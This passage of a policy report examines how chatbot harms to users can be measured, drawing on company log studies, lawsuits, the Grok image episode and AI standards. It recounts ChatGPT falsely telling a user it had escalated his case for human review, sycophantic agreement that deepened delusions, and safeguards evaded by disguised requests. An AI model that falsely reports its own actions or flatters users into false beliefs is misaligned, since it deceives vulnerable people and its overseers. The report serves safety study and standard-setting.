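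Many good chatbots would also fail under a rule that allowed no failures. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 3,000 conversations without a failure only 22% of the time. To raise its chance of passing to about 80%, while still passing a chatbot with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only 5% of the time, a tester would need about 19,400 conversations and would have to allow up to 12 failures.

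A program can hold 19,400 conversations, but they may not be independent. If a tester holds 50 conversations with each of 60 simulated users, and results for the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 conversations contain about as much information as 500 independent ones. Finding no failures then rules out a failure rate above 0.6%, whereas 3,000 independent conversations would rule out a rate above 0.1%. Adding new simulated users therefore improves the estimate more than holding extra conversations with the existing ones.

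Errors by the AI judge also limit what a test can show. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000, and experts would have to read them all before anyone could call the test clean. The judge in MHSafeEval would raise far more if it performed on ordinary conversations as it did on the experts' sample. A judge that missed half of the real failures would double the lowest failure rate that a clean test could rule out.

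Running more simulated conversations cannot correct for simulated users who behave differently from the public. The calculation gives an upper limit on failures only among users like those in the test. In the medical trial, a million simulated patients would have produced a very precise estimate of 60.7%, but the figure for real people was below 34.5%.

Finding a common problem takes far fewer people than ruling out a rare one. With 300 participants, a trial could measure a rate like 34.5% to within about five percentage points either way, which is easily enough to detect a gap of that size. A standard could therefore require thousands of simulated conversations to look for rare failures, and a trial with a few hundred people to check whether results from simulated users predict results from real ones.

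## Records of deployed chatbots and individual cases

Companies hold records of what people write to their chatbots, so they can study these users without simulating them. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have searched millions of conversations for signs of trouble, and lawsuits and consenting users have provided a few transcripts. Researchers can find distress in these records that is too rare for a trial to detect, but they can seldom tell whether the chatbot caused it.

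### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of each of three problems in their conversations. OpenAI gave no headcounts, but the Australian Psychological Society calculated them for the first two problems, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the total had passed 900 million by February 2026, but gives no new shares. The 900 million column below therefore assumes that the shares stayed the same.

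| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, if 800 million use ChatGPT | People, if 900 million do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. With 800 million users, the number of people showing at least one sign could range from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, to just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

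The shares of messages showing these signs were much smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for emotional attachment. Quoting the share of messages instead of the share of users can make the same problem sound several times rarer.

OpenAI detects these conversations with an automated system based on written guides to the signs of each problem. It warns that the estimates may change materially, and that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. It did not publish error rates with the estimates, and even a tiny false-alarm rate would matter. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms among 800 million people, and only 160,000 of the 560,000 people flagged for psychosis or mania would be real cases. If it also missed half of the real cases, the true number would be 320,000.

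The estimates also cover a single week. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15%, but if different people did each week, it would be close to 8%. A committee that wanted companies to publish such figures would have to specify the period as well as the definition.

### Anthropic's study of users' judgement

A company can also search its records for what the chatbot did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next.

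Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Some conversations also contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.048%, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, people had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it afterwards.

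Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, so a company that relied on complaints would hear from few of them.

These rates are shares of conversations, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's shares of users. They also depend heavily on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. If people started using Claude more for coding, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for relationship conversations stayed the same.

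The published margins of error are narrow, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for adopted false beliefs. But they cover only chance variation in which conversations were sampled, not mistakes by the model that rated them. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial screening also discarded more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

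The study is more persuasive about how the harm happens. Claude seldom made things up. It most often distorted reality by enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already believed, and in most of these cases the problem got worse as the conversation went on. This fits Chandra and colleagues' mathematical model, in which a chatbot that reported only true facts could still lead someone into a delusion.

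In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Those conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the models, the people who gave ratings and their trust in AI may all have changed.

Anthropic published the prompts it used for the ratings, so other companies could run the same classification on their own chatbots. A committee could use the prompts to make companies' figures comparable, but it would first need a stricter check of the severe ratings.

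### Heavy users and the limits of averages

Counting conversations doesn't show whether the same few people account for most of the trouble. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, followed individual users instead. They built 25 classifiers and ran them on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier used a language model to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name.

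The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often.

The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users had few or no conversations that triggered them, often less than 1%. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months of the study, most people's use became less emotional or stayed the same, but a small group's use became more emotional.

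The researchers deliberately chose heavy users of one feature, so none of these figures is an estimate for all ChatGPT users. They checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as general patterns rather than a precise reading of any one conversation. The classifier results were consistent with what people said about themselves. Among around 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often.

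The same paper shows how logs could mislead someone into thinking that voice makes ChatGPT more emotional. In a preliminary sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the team randomly assigned people to voice or text in its four-week trial, the classifiers that examine the chatbot's own messages fired more often in text. Much of the difference in the logs probably came from who chose to use voice and what they used it for.

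### Allan Brooks and the flags

One complete transcript can reveal things that a classifier run on millions of conversations will miss. Allan Brooks talked with ChatGPT for nearly a month in May 2025 and came to believe he had found critical flaws in internet security and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025).

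When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and had manually raised a flag. Hours later, it told him the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such ability.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team to report severe psychological harm. He received instructions for changing the name that ChatGPT called him and, after he objected, a general message about chatbots making mistakes.

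According to Adler, OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages that ChatGPT sent to Brooks. This suggests that the company could have detected the problem with technology it already had, though it does not prove that OpenAI was running those tools on his conversations at the time or that anyone saw a warning. To catch this failure, a standard would have to cover whether a company uses its detection tools on real conversations and who does what when they flag a message, not only whether it has such tools.

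Two of the failures would be easy to test for, even without an agreed measure of delusion. A tester can ask a chatbot to report a conversation to its developer and compare the reply with what the product can do. An auditor can read a sample of complaints about psychological harm and check whether a qualified person dealt with them.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of ChatGPT for flattering its users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using. Three days later it began to reverse the update, after users posted examples of absurd praise and agreement.

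OpenAI wrote in its account of the episode, published that May, that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because the users' approval was part of the problem. Anthropic's data on thumbs-up ratings support this, as do experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred the chatbot that took their side. OpenAI said it would let testers' concerns block future releases even when the numbers looked good. A standard could include a similar rule, and an auditor could check a company's records to see whether it had followed the rule.

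Removing one bad version did not end the problem, since Brooks's delusion developed in May, after the withdrawal.

### The Raine lawsuit and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT engaged in harmful conversation with him for months and helped him write a suicide note (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint also says ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who understood him. The complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

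OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it said he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used the chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times.

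The family's lawyers cite a different count. They say OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by the son, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Both sides' numbers could be correct, but neither proves much. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the 100 referrals. A test that scored each reply separately would have given ChatGPT credit for every referral, whatever it wrote in between.

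In its filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company says that he broke its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

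If OpenAI's account is right, the Raine case combines two kinds of interaction risk, because the user who manipulated the chatbot was also the person harmed. A standard could still cover it as reasonably foreseeable misuse, because a teenager in distress might predictably give a false reason for asking. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week also suggests that such conversations are foreseeable, although it published that figure six months after Raine died.

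A court may view the case differently because it has to decide whether the company is legally responsible for the death, which requires proof of what caused it. A standards committee only needs to know that such a failure can happen and that a developer could do something to prevent it.

The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026, a judge coordinated it with 11 others, including a suit by Brooks, and paused them all until a new judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). The Raine family had opposed the move. In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the litigation for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more private suits from October are likely to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at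 OpenAI* (2026). None of these steps establishes that any of the allegations is true.

In a petition for coordination filed with the San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs object to much more than weak filtering. They say that ChatGPT fostered dependence by remembering intimate details, acting like a human, flattering users and being constantly available. Many people want most of these features, so a standards committee could not simply ban them. It would have to decide when they become dangerous and for whom.

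### Grok and sexualised images of real people

In the Grok episode, users harmed other people. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

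X first limited the image feature to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators acted before it was clear whether these changes worked. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began a formal inquiry into X under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act later in January.

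This episode gives less support than it might seem to the claim that technical safeguards are not enough. Many users did not need to trick Grok because a plain request worked. A tester could have found the problem with one photograph and one prompt. The obvious remedy was a technical block, an ordinary safeguard that a conventional security standard could have required.

But the social network made the harm much worse, because anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok post an altered version where she and her followers would see it. A test of the image model alone would not have measured that added harm, so an assessor would have had to examine the model and the network together.

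Outsiders could count the images within weeks because they were public. The conversations of people like Brooks are private, so only the company can estimate how many there are.

### What logs and cases can establish

A single transcript can prove that a failure is possible, even without an estimate of how often it happens. In Brooks's transcript, ChatGPT falsely told him it had reported their conversation, and a developer who reads it can learn how that happened. Such evidence is often sufficient to justify a new test.

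Establishing the cause of a death or a delusion is much harder, because people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some would have discussed their feelings with it, leaving transcripts that their families would find painful to read. ChatGPT may still have contributed to some deaths or prevented others, but we can't determine how many from the transcripts alone.

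OpenAI's estimates have the same limitation. They would be equally high whether ChatGPT had caused all of the detected distress or none of it. Whatever the cause, a committee can still use them to see how many people a safeguard would need to reach.

Lawsuits cannot provide a rate of serious harm either. Most people who suffer harm never sue, and the number of suits also depends on publicity and on whether lawyers expect to win. Twelve coordinated cases among hundreds of millions of users therefore do not show that serious harm is extremely rare.

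Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities for *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*. The largest theme under self-regulation, covering addiction, dependence and damaged relationships, accounted for 14.85% of the posts in their breakdown. One of the two communities is called ChatbotAddiction, so that figure reflects where the researchers looked. The posts are more useful for learning what worries people, and what a test might look for, than for estimating how common the problem is.

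Company records can provide the number of users or conversations needed to calculate how often a problem occurs, but only if companies publish it. A standard could require them to state how many users or conversations they examined, over what period, and how often their classifiers produced false positives and false negatives. Without this information, a fall in the reported rate could mean that the chatbot became safer, its users changed, or the company adjusted the classifier.

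### The privacy cost of monitoring

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a company can't measure these harms without examining what users wrote. How much privacy users lose depends on whether the company wants to estimate how common the harms are or to help a particular person.

Estimating a rate takes relatively little data. Measuring a rate of 0.076% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, requires about 500,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is 0.5% of one day's conversations for a chatbot that has 100 million a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use as an example. Software can do most of the analysis. Anthropic's system gave the researchers summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations, and OpenAI's system produced only labels.

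Privacy rules restricted Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not see whether someone's beliefs became more extreme from one week to the next. Phang and colleagues could follow people over time, but only by linking the labels to internal user identifiers. People also have to read some of the conversations to check how often a classifier is wrong. A company could ask users for permission, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

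Helping a particular person is far more intrusive, because the company has to scan everyone's conversations and then identify the user. OpenAI already sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT. In February 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for it to notify when the adult may need support. If a system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, as assumed earlier, and alerted someone about every flagged adult, it would raise 400,000 false alarms a week. For some people, an unexpected message to a relative about their mental health would be harmful. Others might stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have nobody else to talk to.

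OpenAI's trusted contact feature avoids part of the problem by letting adults choose whether to use it. But someone who believes, as Brooks did, that he has made a world-changing discovery may see no reason to sign up.

Lawsuits can expose private conversations too. OpenAI submitted Raine's transcripts to the court under seal and argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted them selectively. OpenAI later reported that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. Transcripts may be the best evidence in such a case, but they can contain private details about friends and relatives who never used the chatbot.

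Regulators are asking for more protection of both users' safety and their privacy. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states object that ChatGPT conversations encouraged violence, suicide or delusions, that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and that it did too little to find out which of its users are children. A company might need to collect more information to prevent harmful conversations and identify children, but less to address the complaint about children's data.

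Monitoring can also affect a company's legal position. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A company that examined its users' conversations more closely would find it harder to claim ignorance, which gives it a reason not to look. A standard could weaken that incentive by requiring every company to measure the same few risks on a random sample of conversations, with limits on who may read them and how long the company may keep them. Alerts about individuals could remain a separate decision, with stricter conditions.

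## What published standards say about user behaviour

Published standards address user behaviour more often than their critics suggest. Under several of them, developers should consider foreseeable misuse, and in June 2026 IEEE published one that is almost entirely about how chatbots relate to people. But none of the AI documents is binding on companies by itself, and most specify what a company should do without limiting how much harm its users may suffer. Older standards for medical devices and cars go further and require makers to test how people use their products.

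### Management, risk and impact standards from ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. Companies adopt it voluntarily, though a customer can demand a certificate before signing a contract. The standard requires an organisation to assess how both the intended use and foreseeable misuse of its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

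An auditor could therefore ask the maker of a companion chatbot how it had assessed the risk of emotional dependence, and a company that had never considered the risk would have to explain why. But a company with proper records could pass even if many of its users were dependent, because the standard does not define dependence, prescribe a test for it or set a limit on it.

Two related documents offer guidance but set no requirements, so a company cannot be certified for following them. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000, the general guidance on risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Under the guidance, organisations should also consider effects on other people, but a company could still record its users' growing dependence mainly as a risk of lawsuits, or even as success in keeping customers. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), on impact assessment,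 suits interaction risk better because it starts with the people affected. It explains how to record a system's intended uses, its foreseeable misuse, and the benefits and harms that each group might experience.

A fourth project, ISO/IEC 25029, comes closer to covering manipulation. It deals with nudging, which means steering people's choices through the way options appear, without ruling any of them out. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the standard will contain requirements for the responsible design of "AI-enhanced nudging" and a set of key indicators. In February 2026 the committee expected to finish dealing with comments by early March and then put the draft to a ballot. Indicators would give an assessor something to measure, although a nudge in a menu is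 much easier to isolate than one spread over a month of conversation.

### Human-AI Configuration in NIST's profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as AI 600-1, is a profile for generative AI that supplements the agency's general framework. It is voluntary guidance, not a formal standard. One of the twelve risks it lists is "Human-AI Configuration", which covers interactions that lead people to treat a system as human, defer to it too readily, rely on it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. It also covers cases where experts avoid a system that would have helped them.

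NIST's profile discusses jailbreaking, or manipulating prompts to get round a system's controls, under dangerous, violent or hateful content, and links regular adversarial testing to information security. It therefore usefully separates users who manipulate the chatbot from users whom the chatbot harms. But NIST then confuses this distinction by suggesting in a footnote that companies could group Human-AI Configuration under "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)". That grouping would cover people such as the man with kidney disease who trusted an answer about painkillers, though he had no malice towards anyone.

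The suggested actions on Human-AI Configuration are mostly sensible and procedural. They include giving users a way to complain and seek recourse, deciding which kinds of question a chatbot should refuse, and monitoring the outcomes of people's use of the system. Another is for companies to take account of users' emotional entanglement with a system when they retire it.

NIST's profile comes close to interaction-level evaluation in one action, which suggests involving end users in prototyping and testing, and covering situations such as crises. An outsider could ask for the records of those tests, but the profile does not specify how many people should take part or what result would be good enough.

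NIST suggests that companies set minimum thresholds when deciding whether to release a system. It links this suggestion to weapons information, false content and violent or hateful material, but not to Human-AI Configuration, the risk category that includes over-reliance. A company could therefore follow the suggestion without setting a level of over-reliance at which it would hold back a product.

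NIST also suggests that companies document the risks they cannot measure quantitatively and explain why. This would work well in a formal standard. A chatbot company with no measure of dependence would then have to say so in writing. An auditor could check for this statement, and customers and regulators would know not to treat a good safety score as evidence about dependence.

The profile's emphasis partly reflects how NIST organised the work. The public working group concentrated on governance, content provenance (tracing where material came from and how it has changed), testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. Many of the profile's actions concern provenance, which helps people judge whether a photograph is real but does little for someone who already knows that the affectionate messages they receive come from a chatbot.

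### IEEE 7014.1 and emulated empathy

IEEE 7014.1 is the clearest example of a standard written about interaction. IEEE (2026) describes it as a recommended practice for the ethical use of emulated empathy in general-purpose AI. It applies to products marketed as companions, assistants, agents, co-pilots or personal AI. About 70 people worked on its 29 recommendations, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*. The recommendations cover a product from first concept to withdrawal, and their topics include deception, nudging, flattery, emotional dependency, sexual interaction, child protection, and "ghostbots" that imitate the dead.

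Including assistants greatly widens the standard's reach. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, in which 78% said they used ChatGPT. The most common reason for using a companion was to get advice, and only about 5% cited romance or sex. A standard that covered only apps sold as virtual girlfriends would have missed most of these teenagers' conversations.

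Andrew McStay, who chaired the working group, says the standard distinguishes weak from strong empathy. A system with weak empathy detects a person's emotional state and responds to it without feeling anything, and McStay thinks today's systems have only this kind. Strong empathy adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility for the other person. A product that emulates empathy appears to have the strong kind but has only the weak kind. The central harm in the standard is blurring the two, which misleads users about what they are dealing with.

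Defining the harm as a false belief lets researchers measure it by asking people what they believe, but the belief may not be the main problem. In McStay's survey, 77% of the teenagers already knew that AI cannot feel, so a reminder would tell them nothing new, though it could help the rest. Another finding was that 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with AI, and some of these teenagers may understand what they are talking to.

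McStay lists several remedies from the standard. A product should explain weak empathy when someone signs up, repeat the explanation during long sessions and mark replies that simulate emotional support. It should also look for early signs of dependency and direct distressed users to human help. The first few are easy to test. An outsider could open an account, talk for three hours and count the reminders, if the company or a regulator had specified how often they should appear.

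These notices are also probably among the weaker remedies. Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot's approval swayed people even when they knew it came from an AI, and Guide 51 ranks information for the user last among ways to reduce risk. An assessor who tested only what was easy to test could certify a chatbot because its warnings were good.

Detecting dependency could do more good but is much harder to check. The company would have to decide which signs to look for and over what period, and measure how often its detector was wrong. An outsider would need access to conversations or to reliable statistics about them. Referrals to human help look easier to check, since a tester can simulate a distressed user and see whether the chatbot refers them. But an assessor who only counted referrals would learn as little as in the Raine case.

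The standard also recommends that companies design for users' wellbeing instead of the time they spend in the app. An auditor could check which metrics managers use to choose between two versions of a chatbot, since the company's intentions can't be inferred from the chatbot's replies. A company that judged its releases mainly by users' approval would have trouble showing that it followed this recommendation.

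A rule against deception is difficult to test because an assessor would have to know what the user understood, as well as what the chatbot wrote. The words "I missed you" could mislead a lonely person, but a user who asked the chatbot to play a jealous pirate has agreed to a fiction. In *When is Deception OK?*, a paper by members of the working group, Bakir, Bennet and colleagues (2024) discuss contexts in which deception by an empathic system might be acceptable or even beneficial, and admit that there are no easy answers.

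In IEEE's terminology, a standard sets mandatory requirements using "shall", while a recommended practice uses "should", so a company can depart from a recommendation without breaching anything. IEEE runs a certification programme for AI ethics, but certifying products against IEEE 7014.1 would require someone to turn its recommendations into checks with definite answers.

The Emotional AI Lab, which supported the work, presents the document as a benchmark that regulators and courts can cite when judging whether a design is reasonable. McStay, who chairs the working group, concedes that a standard "counts for little until regulators give it teeth" by referring to it in codes, purchasing rules or compliance guidance. The concession is more credible because the chair has good reason to promote the standard. Even before regulators act, a lawyer could ask a company to explain why it ignored published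 advice on dependency.

### The European drafts on risk and logging

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, has taken a more conventional approach. Its main document for interaction risk is prEN 18228, a risk management standard that was still a draft in late 2026. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their national members for comment in May. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, gives a public enquiry period of 11 September to 11 November. CEN's *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

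That date could slip, but a poor first reception would not necessarily cause a long delay. The draft on quality management failed its first vote and attracted 1,288 comments by the end of January 2026, ETUC reports. The EU had still listed the finished standard in its Official Journal by October. If the EU also lists the risk management standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Those requirements are for high-risk systems, which do not automatically include companion chatbots. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give companies this presumption, because CEN and CENELEC do not intend it for harmonisation under the Act, although they are considering adopting it in Europe.

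The draft takes its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse from the AI Act and gives such misuse, whether intentional or not, its own clause under risk analysis. CEN defines a system's intended purpose partly by the company's promotional material, so a company that advertises its chatbot as a friend cannot easily treat friendship as an unexpected use. A company that advertises its chatbot only as a homework helper still has to consider the risk when children confide in it, because that behaviour is foreseeable.

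The draft's definition of harm is also wider than Guide 51's. It covers damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. The harm can be psychological, and the person affected need not be aware of the interference or suffer any loss from it. If courts held that covert manipulation interfered with a person's freedom of thought, a company would have to analyse that risk even if its chatbot never made anyone ill. The draft treats everyone under 18 as vulnerable and recognises that adults can become vulnerable temporarily, for example when they lose a job or their health changes.

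But the draft leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company must set objective criteria, and an assessor can check whether it has done so and met them. Suppose two companies sell near-identical companion chatbots, and one tolerates signs of dependence in up to 1% of its users, the other in up to 0.1%. If 0.5% of each product's users showed such signs, the stricter company's product would fail and the other would pass.

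Over-reliance gets less attention than misuse. The draft risk management standard's contents list has a clause on misuse but none on over-reliance, although a company could treat over-reliance as unintentional misuse or as a risk of the intended use. It would fit naturally in a standard on human oversight. In February 2026 the committee planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, prEN 18229-1. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the version released for comment in May, covers only logging.

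Logs could at least help investigators after something has gone wrong. The logging draft requires a company to assess whether a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm and, if so, to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a delusion that develops over a month, the company would have to keep records for much longer than a single conversation, which would leave the user with less privacy.

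The risk management draft provides for testing in real-world conditions, which may include a usability study. It borrows some vocabulary from medicine, including a definition of informed consent taken from a standard for clinical investigations, with "clinical investigation" replaced by "real-world conditions testing". But the draft defines such testing as temporary and concerned with the system's intended purpose. A two-week trial of a homework helper might show whether children learned algebra but miss the few who had started talking to it at three in the morning.

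A proposal for a separate European standard on interaction risk might have had to wait. In September 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work decided to postpone new proposals not directly linked to the AI Act request until the mandated standards reached the public enquiry stage, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The board acknowledged that some proposals responded to real market needs, but gave priority to the standards companies needed for legal compliance.

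### A security standard for comparison

AI security standards are written to protect systems against attackers. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Typical threats include corrupting the training data, stealing the model, and hiding instructions in a web page that the system will later read. Developers have to analyse such threats, control access, keep track of the system's components, test its security before release and monitor it afterwards. The standard is voluntary, though a regulator or customer can require it.

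An assessor can verify much of this without studying users' states of mind. For example, an assessor can check whether a company has an inventory of its components, and a tester can try to access something that should be out of reach. However, the standard does not set a maximum success rate for persuasive messages. A developer whose threat analysis overlooked the kind of persuasion used in the Wharton experiments might test only technical attacks.

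JTC 21 is drafting its own cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems, prEN 18282. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says it will cover organisational and technical measures throughout a system's life, including ways to prevent and detect attacks on weaknesses specific to AI. Neither document would do much to protect someone like the man with kidney disease, because his case involved no attack.

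### How medical device makers test for use errors

Makers of medical devices faced a similar problem long before chatbots. An infusion pump can work as designed and still kill a patient if a nurse enters 100 millilitres an hour instead of 10. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, calls this a use error, which is an action or failure to act that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term does not imply that the user was careless.

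The standard turns this idea into a series of steps. The manufacturer describes the intended users, where they will use the device and what tasks they will perform. It then identifies possible use errors and writes scenarios in which those errors could cause harm. It tests and improves versions of the controls and displays while the design can still change. Finally, it evaluates the finished interface on scenarios selected for their risk, typically by watching representative users carry them out.

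In a test of the pump, nurses might programme several doses in a mock ward while alarms sound and a colleague asks questions. If an error could lead to harm, the manufacturer must find its cause, such as a decimal point that is hard to see, and decide whether a better design could reduce the risk. An outsider can check who took part, what they had to do, which errors they made and how the manufacturer responded. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators in several countries recognise it, and a manufacturer that ignored it would have to demonstrate safe use another way.

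The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that these tests include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one user in ten would make a particular error, a group of 15 has a 79% chance of including someone who makes it. For an error that one user in 100 would make, the chance is only 14%. Tests this small are likely to find a confusing display but will usually miss rare reactions, which for a chatbot could include the most serious ones.

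The approach transfers best to chatbots with a narrow task. The Oxford-led trial of medical advice was much like a usability test, and a committee could require a similar trial for any chatbot marketed for health advice. The committee would have to specify the scenarios, participants and comparison group.

An open-ended conversation has no equivalent of the correct dose. When a person asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, there may be no right answer, and even if there is one, an assessor will not know it. Every nurse who uses the pump also sees the same buttons, while a chatbot produces a new reply each time and may behave differently after an update. The nurse's error shows up within minutes, but a companion chatbot could pass a one-hour test with every participant and still make some of them dependent months later.

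Growing attached to a companion chatbot is neither a use error nor misuse. IEC 62366-1 also excludes "abnormal use", meaning deliberate acts that no reasonable change to the interface could prevent. Someone who invents a locksmith to get instructions for breaking into a car might fall under that exclusion. The standard therefore fits honest misunderstanding much better than manipulation of the chatbot or emotional dependence.

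### How car makers deal with foreseeable misuse

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, deals with automated driving functions that cause danger without breaking down. A camera might mistake a white lorry for the sky, or a driver might trust a lane-keeping system enough to start reading messages. The standard covers both technical limitations and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

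Misuse can cause danger directly, as when a driver turns on a function meant for motorways in a crowded town, or make a danger harder to control, as when a driver looking at a phone cannot take over in time. The maker has to identify such behaviour, assess its possible consequences, improve the function where necessary and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

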